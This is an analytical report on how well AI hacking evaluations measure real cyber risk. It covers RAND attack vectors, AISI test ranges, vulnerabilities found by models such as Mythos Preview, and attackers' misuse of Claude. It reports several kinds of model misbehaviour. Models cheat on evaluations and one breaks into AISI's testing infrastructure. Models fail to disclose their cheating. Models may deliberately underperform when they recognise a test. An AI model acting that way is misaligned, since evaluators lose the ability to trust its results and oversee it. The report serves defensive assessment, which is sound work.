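| Bypassing the main security system | Misconfiguration; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in | Up to 3 of 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that make the system run code; model extraction; model distillation | Rarely |
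| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching machines with no network connection; side channels such as leaked signals; eavesdropping and wiretaps | None |
| Unauthorised physical access | Access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover | None |
| Supply chain attacks | Services and equipment the target uses; code and infrastructure built into its software; vendors with access to information | Rarely |
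| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approves | None |

On this count, the tests regularly exercise about 11 of the 38 vectors, mostly those that involve code and credentials. Adding more puzzles doesn't necessarily cover the others. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But making a puzzle about exploiting software harder doesn't make it test other kinds of attack.

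The count overstates the gap for most defenders, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Stealing a retailer's customer database, for example, doesn't require a military takeover. But some of the untested routes are ordinary and cheap enough for an OC1 attacker to afford. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and a $400-a-month phishing service that can defeat multifactor authentication.

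The hacking group Lapsus$, which included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and other large companies. Its methods included targeted phishing and SIM swapping, in which an attacker takes over someone's phone number. The group's score on a set of reverse-engineering puzzles would have been a poor measure of how dangerous it was. Similarly, arunninghacker argues in *Exploits Were Never the Point* that attackers often use exploits without depending on them. The post draws on a survey of 25 professional red-teamers, who break into networks to test them, and 46 incidents from CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team.

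The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every attacker from OC1 to OC5. Their study concerned research know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation, so the finding may apply less to model weights. Still, it means the missing vectors matter at every level.

AI may be able to help with attack vectors that hacking tests don't cover. For example, a model can write a convincing job application for someone trying to infiltrate a company, but hacking scores provide almost no evidence of how well it would do this. An attack that involves plugging in a USB cable still needs a person, however high the model scores.

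### What RAND's feasibility scores mean

The experts gave each vector a score from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) at each of the five attacker levels. RAND defines the score as the rough likelihood that a single operation at that level could carry out the attack in the real world. The attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if more steps are needed. Breaking into a random employee's laptop that has no useful permissions doesn't count.

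The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, with only the security measures that are available everywhere. For vectors aimed at a particular defence, such as hardware protection, they assumed that the defence was present. A high score for OC1 is therefore weak evidence that an amateur could succeed against a company at SL3.

RAND's definition combines three conditions. The target must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to accept the cost and risk:

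feasibility ≈ P(weakness exists) × P(attacker can exploit it) × P(attacker is willing)

Suppose 40% of targets have a certain weakness, an attacker can exploit it 70% of the time when it is present, and he is willing to try 80% of the time when he can. The overall probability of a successful attack is then about 22%. Most AI hacking tests measure only the second of these probabilities, because the tester puts the weakness there and tells the model to attack, which sets the other two to 100%. Even with a perfect test score, the overall probability would be only 32%.

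The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion, and it overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases. Each score describes the level's most capable kind of attacker for that vector. At OC3, that could be an insider for one vector and a ransomware gang for another, so a single real attacker may match few of the OC3 scores.

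Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND generally introduces protection against a vector at the lowest level where its score is above 1, so a system at SL3 may have no specific protection against these eight.

RAND's descriptions of individual attack vectors suggest that states differ from criminal groups partly in their influence and legal power. To put a backdoor in widely used infrastructure, an attacker needs influence over technical standards or products, which few organisations have besides some states and large technology companies. A state can obtain zero-days in bulk by legally requiring researchers to report them. Better hacking ability doesn't provide this influence or legal power. RAND expects only a few states to manage attacks on foundational encryption, but better hacking ability could help more there, because a sufficiently good model might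 find a mathematical flaw.

Experts agreed fairly well about attacks through code, credentials and access controls, and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about attacks through physical access, supply chains and human sources, and about attackers at OC4 and OC5. AI tests therefore add the most evidence in the areas where experts already agree.

### Why a score can be too high

AISI's ranges have had no human defenders, so in this respect they fall short even of RAND's security level 1 (SL1), which includes a basic ability to respond to incidents. SL2 adds qualified security staff who are available at all times, and SL3 adds honeypots (decoy systems that reveal intruders) and automated detection of unusual activity.

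A test without defenders also doesn't penalize a model for actions that would alert them. Suppose each failed action has an independent 2% chance of causing an alert that ends the attack. An attacker who makes 10 failed attempts before reaching the goal would succeed 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), while one who makes 100 would succeed only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Both would receive full marks on a range that ignores alerts. Testers could publish the number of failed logins, scans and crashed services per run, which would let a defender estimate this effect without paying for a live security team.

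A third advantage is that test puzzles have solutions. Someone attacking a real company has to decide when to give up, because there may be no way in that they can find. A model in a test loses nothing by trying until its budget runs out. Zero Energy was an exception, since AISI had planned no route through it.

When AISI misconfigured one of its hacking tasks so that nobody could solve it, the model tried to break into AISI's own testing infrastructure by writing code and running it on an external service on the open internet. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

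### How often models cheat

The incident comes from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which looked for cheating across AISI's cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A separate AI model read the record of each run and flagged violations, and AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had identified.

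All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Number of runs |
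|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Each rate has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points, so we can't use the results to rank the three OpenAI models. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them.

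The rates count all attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. A model that honestly solves 60% of its tasks and tries to cheat in 14% of its runs would score 74% if every attempt worked on a task it would otherwise have failed. That is the worst case, but a tester who marks only the final answer could not rule it out. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

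AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing its capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores AISI has reported. It is a bigger concern for testers with less time or less access to the records, and AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models did not consistently disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden act in 40% of its cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

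The tools that make tests realistic also make cheating easier. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an agent that can write and run code has many opportunities to find unintended solutions. Internet access creates the same problem. When AISI compared an existing range with a new one, in 122 runs by seven models, it left internet access on because human attackers would have it. A model can use that access to read about a known vulnerability, as a real attacker would, but it can also look for a published solution to the test, which wouldn't exist for a real target.

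Some cheating demonstrates hacking ability. A model that breaks into the machine running the test may have done something harder than the test required. But that ability doesn't help a criminal who wants one company's files if the model uses it on other targets, and an AI agent that attacks unrelated systems could expose his operation. Testers should therefore record such a run as a failure at the assigned task and report the break-in separately.

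### Why a score can be too low

Tests can also underestimate what an attacker could do with a model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the software a tester builds around a model is only one possible design. Attackers may build something better, and they only need it to work for their own kind of attack, while a tester usually wants one set-up for every task. Token caps add to the underestimate, because an attacker can pay for longer attempts than the tester allowed.

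Models may also behave differently in tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might try less hard, which would be difficult to notice because deliberate failure can look just like inability.

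Most puzzle and range results also come from models working alone, which makes the results very sensitive to a single weak point. If a model completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack 99.5% of the time each but the remaining step only 40% of the time, it will finish the whole attack in about 34% of attempts (0.995³¹ × 0.4). If a person could reliably do the difficult step, perhaps by phoning a help desk or recognising an unusual piece of equipment, the rate would rise to about 86%. Tested alone, the model would appear unreliable, even though one competent helper would make it dependable. The students who mostly passed commands between a chatbot and a computer showed, however, that the benefit depends on the helper.

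A test that is too easy also fails to show a model's full ability. Retiring such a test, as OpenAI did with its capture-the-flag set, makes sense for measuring new models, but it ends the series of results that would show how much they had improved.

There is no reason to expect errors in the two directions to cancel out. A low token cap understates capability most for attackers who can afford far more tokens, while a test without defenders overstates it most for well-defended targets. The same score can therefore be too low for a well-funded gang attacking a company with no security monitoring, and too high for an amateur using the model's default settings against a bank with security staff on duty overnight. Adjusting every score by a fixed percentage would make at least one of these estimates worse.

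### What isolated tasks miss

Irregular designed its *CyScenarioBench* benchmark around the difference between doing each part of an attack and carrying out the whole attack, which requires a skill Irregular calls orchestration. For example, an intruder moving through a network has to remember which stolen password opens which machine, decide whether to move on or investigate further, and avoid alerting the defenders. A model may do well on separate tests of scanning, exploiting and gaining privileges but still fail when it has to combine these skills.

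The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, such as adapting a piece of malicious code. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign is a full attack with obstacles, uncertainty and several possible routes. Irregular starts from real incidents and works out what the attackers had to decide and what constrained them. It turns this into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree and keeps it private, so that models can't have learned the answers in training.

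Unlike AISI's ranges, these environments include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions, simulated employees who vary in how alert they are to deception, and, in some scenarios, meeting recordings from which the model has to extract login details. Irregular thus tests social engineering, which most hacking tests leave out, although success depends on how well the simulated employees imitate real ones.

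Irregular also records how a model fails, such as by choosing the wrong branch, losing track of earlier information, or planning an action that is impossible in the network's current state. These records are more useful to a defender than a percentage score. If models mostly fail because they lose track of a long operation, that weakness may disappear with the next release. If they fail because employees refuse to hand over passwords, staff training is probably worth paying for.

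If a model solves every task separately but can't combine them, its task scores make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-5.2-Codex was such a case in Irregular's own tests. Irregular says that tests of isolated tasks hide failures of integration and "therefore underestimate operational risk", but hiding those failures would make the tests overestimate the risk.

Isolated tasks can underestimate the risk from a model that is good at combining information. A puzzle normally ends once the model finds the flag, so the tester never sees whether it could have used a password from one machine to understand another. On Zero Energy, the Astra models combined what they had learned on different systems, which no set of separate puzzles would have measured. A model that writes mediocre exploits but plans well, notices its mistakes and recovers from them could be more dangerous than its puzzle scores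 suggest.

The benchmark is still a working draft, and Irregular acknowledges its limits. Simulated companies can't fully reproduce real ones, the measurements of how errors build up are still coarse, and the scenarios don't yet properly cover several AI agents working together. Keeping the scenarios private protects the results from memorisation, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are realistic.

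### Would a perfect capability test measure risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's more basic objection is that even a test with none of these flaws would provide only part of a risk assessment. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides part of the evidence about frequency. Whether attackers will adopt the capability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise, and helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

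Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Language models could write persuasive phishing emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks, though they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. Attack counts also wouldn't show whether a larger share of recipients fell for the emails.

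They tested their approach on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 realistic prompts based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, phrased neutrally to hide any malicious purpose, and ran each five times.

| Model | Did not refuse | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Despite these numbers, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate. The chatbots sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs or letting complete novices carry out whole attacks.

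Their criticism of the tests themselves applies much less now. They wanted evaluations to cover realistic attacks on valuable targets, such as corporate networks and industrial control systems. AISI's ranges now simulate both. They also asked for economic measures, and AISI now publishes the cost of a run. They thought the skill needed to build custom agents might be holding attackers back, but RAND's follow-up needed only Claude Code and simple prompts.

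Applying their own criteria to the Zero Energy results leads to a more worrying conclusion than "moderate". The attacks were cheap, would be easy to run in parallel and needed no expert guidance, although access to an unrestricted model is still an obstacle. Of the four adoption factors, only the ability to avoid detection is unresolved.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the counterargument that broad testing works as an early warning because nobody can predict which capabilities will become threatening. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is fair, but events since 2025 favour the early-warning view. A researcher who had stopped testing autonomous hacking because attackers weren't yet using it would have missed AI's progress from failing most medium puzzles to taking over a hardened network.

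Even a perfect range would leave the objection about adoption unresolved. It could establish that a model breaks into 90% of networks like a certain hospital's, but the hospital's risk would also depend on whether the gangs that could get the model were short of hackers. If they were short of something else, as phishers may have been short of domain names, the model might change the hospital's risk very little.

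## Do vulnerabilities found in real software confirm the estimates?

Real software offers an outside check on hacking tests. It wasn't built as a test and has no answer key, but its maintainers can confirm or reject what a model reports. Memorised answers are also much less of a worry, because a zero-day has no published write-up for a model to learn from. Anthropic moved much of its testing of Mythos Preview to real software partly for this reason, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

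### From 18 real flaws to thousands

According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, in work by Google's Project Zero. Through most of 2025, such discoveries still numbered in the single digits or tens.

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, took place in that period. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched 54 million lines of code for 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 and patched 43. The organisers already knew where the planted flaws were, but the code was based on real projects, and the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The maintainers of one project had found and fixed one of these flaws in parallel, which independently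 confirmed it.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one scored success, which could be a patch or an assessment of someone else's bug report, so $152 isn't the cost of finding a new vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total. Dividing that by the 18 real flaws gives about $20,000 each, which overstates the cost because most of the work went into the planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found another 83 vulnerabilities in a follow-up hunt that ended in March 2026.

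### What Mythos Preview found and what it cost

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos Preview, in a short prompt, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and reported any it found with steps to reproduce them. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

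One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, a basic internet protocol. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other side has confirmed receiving. An attacker can confirm a range that starts about 2³¹ bytes away from any real data. That distance makes OpenBSD's comparison overflow, so it treats the range as starting both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes.

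Finding the flaw took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, though the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If the order of the runs made no difference, an attacker with $1,000 could have paid for 50 of them and had a 5% chance of including the successful one. With $10,000, the chance would have been 50%.

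The table compares four of the published costs with RAND's budget ceilings. The last column is an inference and concerns money only.

| Work by Mythos Preview | Cost | Lowest level whose budget covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine | Under $1,000 | OC1 |
| Doing the same with two known flaws chained together | Under $2,000 | OC2 |
| Several hundred searches of FFmpeg, a widely used video library | About $10,000 | OC2, barely |
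| 1,000 searches of OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | OC3 |

The cheaper exploits started from flaws that others had already found and fixed. Searching for new flaws cost more and did not guarantee anything an intruder could use. The best-documented find in FFmpeg, for example, was a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit.

### The PHP flaws

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Patch the Planet. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) describes its most important result so far, which was in PHP, the language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but had not worked out how to exploit or fix it. Researchers from Calif, a security company, began an audit with GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026 and found an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August. Under certain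 conditions, it lets an attacker without a login run code on the server. The fix took until 21 October, about six times as long as the discovery.

Experts worked with a model in this case, so it supports the uplift claim more than the autonomy claim. It is also hard to say how much the model contributed, because a flaw can be known for two years without anyone spending that time trying to exploit it.

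### Which steps of an attack the finds demonstrate

A vulnerability is only a possible way in. An attacker has to find it, prove he can trigger it, build an exploit that works reliably, and use it against a chosen target without alerting the defenders. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) divide exploit building into two steps in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. A model first has to turn a flaw into a building block, such as the ability to overwrite a piece of memory, and then combine building blocks into a complete attack. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could do both.

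| Case | New flaw found | Flaw triggered | Working exploit | Undetected use on a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | Yes | Yes, for at least some | Not scored | No |
| OpenBSD | Yes | Yes | Crash only | No |
| FFmpeg | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FreeBSD file server | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linux, over the network | Yes | Many could be | No | No |
| Linux, from an ordinary user account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
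| PHP | Partly, since the maintainers knew of the underlying flaw | Yes | Yes, with human researchers | No |

The clearest example of a model both finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it comes from FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and, after several hours and with no human help beyond the initial request, produced an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the machine. Two features of the target happened to make this easier. The compiler's usual protection against this kind of flaw covers only certain types of data, and the vulnerable code used a different type. FreeBSD also loads its core at a predictable place in memory, so the model didn't have to work out where it was.

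On Linux, where such protections do apply, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them that way. It did exploit flaws from an ordinary user account, in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four of them. An outside attacker would therefore need another way onto the machine before using these exploits.

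In Anthropic's routine tests on open-source code, the model also triggered flaws far more often than it gained control. In one run on each of about 7,000 starting points, it caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories and took complete control of the program in 10 cases, or about one for every 60 lesser crashes. A count of vulnerabilities is therefore a very poor estimate of how many would let an attacker take control.

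An exploit that works on one system may fail on another. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break the specific exploits they published. In their Firefox test, the model wrote 181 working exploits, but the test left out the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has taken over part of the browser. In separate work on real browsers, the model found flaws and built the first stages of attacks by itself, and the researchers then helped it make the attacks more serious.

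None of the cases in the table demonstrates the last step. The researchers worked offline or on their own copies, where a failed attempt has no consequences. AISI's ranges have a similar limitation because they lack active defenders, so the cases from real software don't provide an independent check on that limitation.

### How long people take to build an exploit

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. For known flaws, they say skilled researchers have historically needed days to weeks to write each exploit. The model exploited the two chained Linux flaws in less than a day.

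At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks of a specialist's time would cost $12,000, at least six times what the model cost. The comparison is rough because the testers estimated their own speed and nobody timed them on the same exploits. People who test company networks for a living may also be slower at attacking an operating system than someone who specializes in it.

Even a rough comparison matters for RAND's scale, because an OC2 operation has one person for several weeks. A lone attacker who spent three weeks on an exploit might have no time left for the rest of the operation. If a model develops the exploit overnight, he can spend those weeks scouting the target, getting in and copying files. He still has the people and time of OC2, but he can attempt a kind of operation that used to need a larger team.

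### How many of the reports are right

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of candidate vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the count had reached 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be real.

Maintainers have been harder to convince, most strikingly those of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports to curl from an Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of them. They decided that 19 (76%) were not vulnerabilities and that the other 6 were real but of low severity.

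The two rejection rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The security firms check whether a flaw is real, and Anthropic's 94.2% includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers check whether the flaw lets an attacker do something he shouldn't be able to. The firms also review reports before maintainers see them, while the curl reports reached maintainers without that review. Curl is only one project, however, and may not be typical.

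Severity estimates have followed a similar pattern. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. The samples differ, but a planner estimating the number of serious flaws should probably cut the model's own figure by a third to a half.

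The strongest confirmation comes from organisations that fixed flaws in their own code, since they have little reason to fix flaws that don't exist. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Other claims are harder to use. Anthropic quotes XBOW, which develops AI hacking tools, as calling Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own web exploit benchmark. This is a vendor's opinion based on a benchmark, so it lacks the outside check that real software provides. XBOW has better evidence for its own product. According to Irregular, XBOW's agent reached first place on a HackerOne leaderboard that expert human researchers had historically dominated. IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in Java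 libraries, but Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that they gave no names, severity ratings or time frame.

### Why so few of the flaws have been exploited

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 442 flaws that public records credit Anthropic with finding. It found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, and it sees this low count as a reason to doubt that the flaws are dangerous.

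Two exploited flaws out of 442 is roughly what one would expect from ordinary ones. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google report that attackers had exploited about 0.2% of all disclosed vulnerabilities. At that rate, attackers would exploit about one of 442 flaws, with roughly a one-in-five chance of two or more.

A responsible disclosure programme should also keep exploitation low. Anthropic tells maintainers privately and normally gives them time to release a fix before it publishes details, whereas an attacker who found the same flaw would try to exploit it before it was fixed. The count is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had an equally capable model, although it shows that many discoveries need not lead to many attacks.

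### Having one zero-day and having many

RAND treats individual zero-days and access to zero-days at scale as separate attack vectors. In its advice for SL3, RAND places individual zero-days within reach of OC3 attackers, while access at scale is more typical of states.

AI has made individual zero-days easier to get, but how much easier depends on the software. In November 2026, a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours in a WordPress plugin that runs on more than 40,000 websites (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). An OC1 attacker has more than enough time and money to do this. A small plugin has had far less scrutiny than OpenBSD, so a single feasibility rating for "a zero-day" would hide most of the difference in difficulty between them.

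Bulk access means having a zero-day for whatever the target uses. Suppose a company exposes ten well-checked products to the internet and searching each costs $10,000 to $20,000, as with FFmpeg and OpenBSD. Searching all ten would cost $100,000 to $200,000, which is beyond an OC2 budget but easily within OC3's $1 million. Searching all 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would cost $6.8 million to $13.6 million at the same prices, close to the OC4 ceiling of $10 million. These sums cover searches, not working exploits, and the attacker would also need a model as good as Mythos Preview without its access restrictions. But they suggest that a criminal group could afford something like bulk access against one target, though it would still take a state's budget to have it against everyone.

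A large stock of zero-days may also lose value faster than before. VulnCheck found that duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. IAPS expects individual zero-days to become less valuable to states as more people find the same flaws. If others find and fix 5% of an agency's stock each month, 54% is left after a year (0.95¹²), and at 15% a month, 14% is left (0.85¹²). This would hurt an agency that can search for new flaws on demand much less than a gang that bought three exploits to use for years.

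### Whether cheap discovery raises an attacker's level

Anthropic's searches mostly started from source code, which anyone can download if the software is open source. For closed products, Mythos Preview can reconstruct approximate source code from the program itself, and Carlini and colleagues say this led to exploits for closed-source browsers and operating systems. Maintainers had not yet fixed those flaws when the article appeared, so outsiders could not check the claim. If an attacker has no copy of the software, as with a bank's internal payment system, they have to experiment on the live system, where each failure might alert the bank.

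The need for experts to check suspected flaws hinders attackers less than maintainers. A standard tool detects memory errors automatically, and all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 reported were real. Logic flaws, such as a way around a login page, have no equally reliable automatic check. But the Times Leader editorial reports that a Microsoft tool tested on Linux needed about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. At that price, an attacker could check 100 of them for $360 and stop at the first useful one, while maintainers must handle every report they receive.

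Maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November. Until they fix the rest, anyone else who finds those flaws can exploit them. But attackers can also learn where to look from a released fix. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues before a project has announced the flaw.

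Defenders often take longer to fix flaws than attackers take to exploit them. According to IAPS, the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours in April 2026. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, the Times Leader editorial says. In the PHP case, details leaked before the fix was ready. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports a claim by Cloudflare's chief executive that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. An OC2 attacker who can turn a fix into an exploit within a day gets much of the benefit of a zero-day against any company that takes a month to install the fix.

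So the ability to find software flaws cheaply can move an attacker from OC2 towards OC3 when finding a flaw is his main obstacle. He still lacks an OC3 group's staff and infrastructure, so it helps him much less against a target that has good monitoring and keeps its valuable data away from the machines it exposes. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that only make an attack tedious, which a model can wear down by working through the steps, from hard barriers, which still help. A company at SL2 with an obscure plugin on its public website should therefore plan for zero-day attacks by amateurs, even if its operating systems are as well protected as those of a company at SL3.

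## What do real intrusions show about attackers who use AI?

None of the vulnerability research showed an undetected attack on a chosen target. Criminals and spies attempt such attacks all the time, and AI developers can see some of them because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems. Developers and security companies have now published enough cases to show what some attackers use AI for and how far they get, but the cases are much weaker evidence of how far those attackers would have got without AI.

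### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't random even of the banned accounts.

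Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, technical skill, known links to threat groups and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools that let it act by itself. The last 30 reflect the actual or potential consequences. Claude graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

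This score rates how dangerous someone's use of Claude is, which is different from an OC level. An intelligence agency that used Claude only to polish a phishing email could score lower than a student who let it run a whole attack. The score also doesn't account for the attacker's people, money or months of work.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 50 such accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half and 128 in the second, so detection alone could explain the rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic did strengthen its detection of serious attacks during the year.

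Attackers' use of AI to find accounts inside a network they had already entered rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers, including less skilled ones, are using AI at later stages of an attack.

### Why counting techniques doesn't work

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a weak link between the number of techniques attackers used and their risk scores. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²). The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. When a model can supply a technique on request, using many techniques no longer shows that an attacker spent years learning them.

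The techniques people wanted help with were more informative. Most accounts, 560 of them, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is moving between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The difference may partly reflect how Anthropic built the score, since getting deep into a network increases the potential harm. The data also cover only what attackers asked Claude to do, so the 54 would not include a skilled intruder who moved through networks by hand.

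Guru and colleagues expect this signal to weaken as more attackers use AI inside networks. They think the software around the model will matter more, because it determines whether the model can carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Yet dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

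Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attacking and which data to take. A framework they had built divided the work among copies of Claude Code. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

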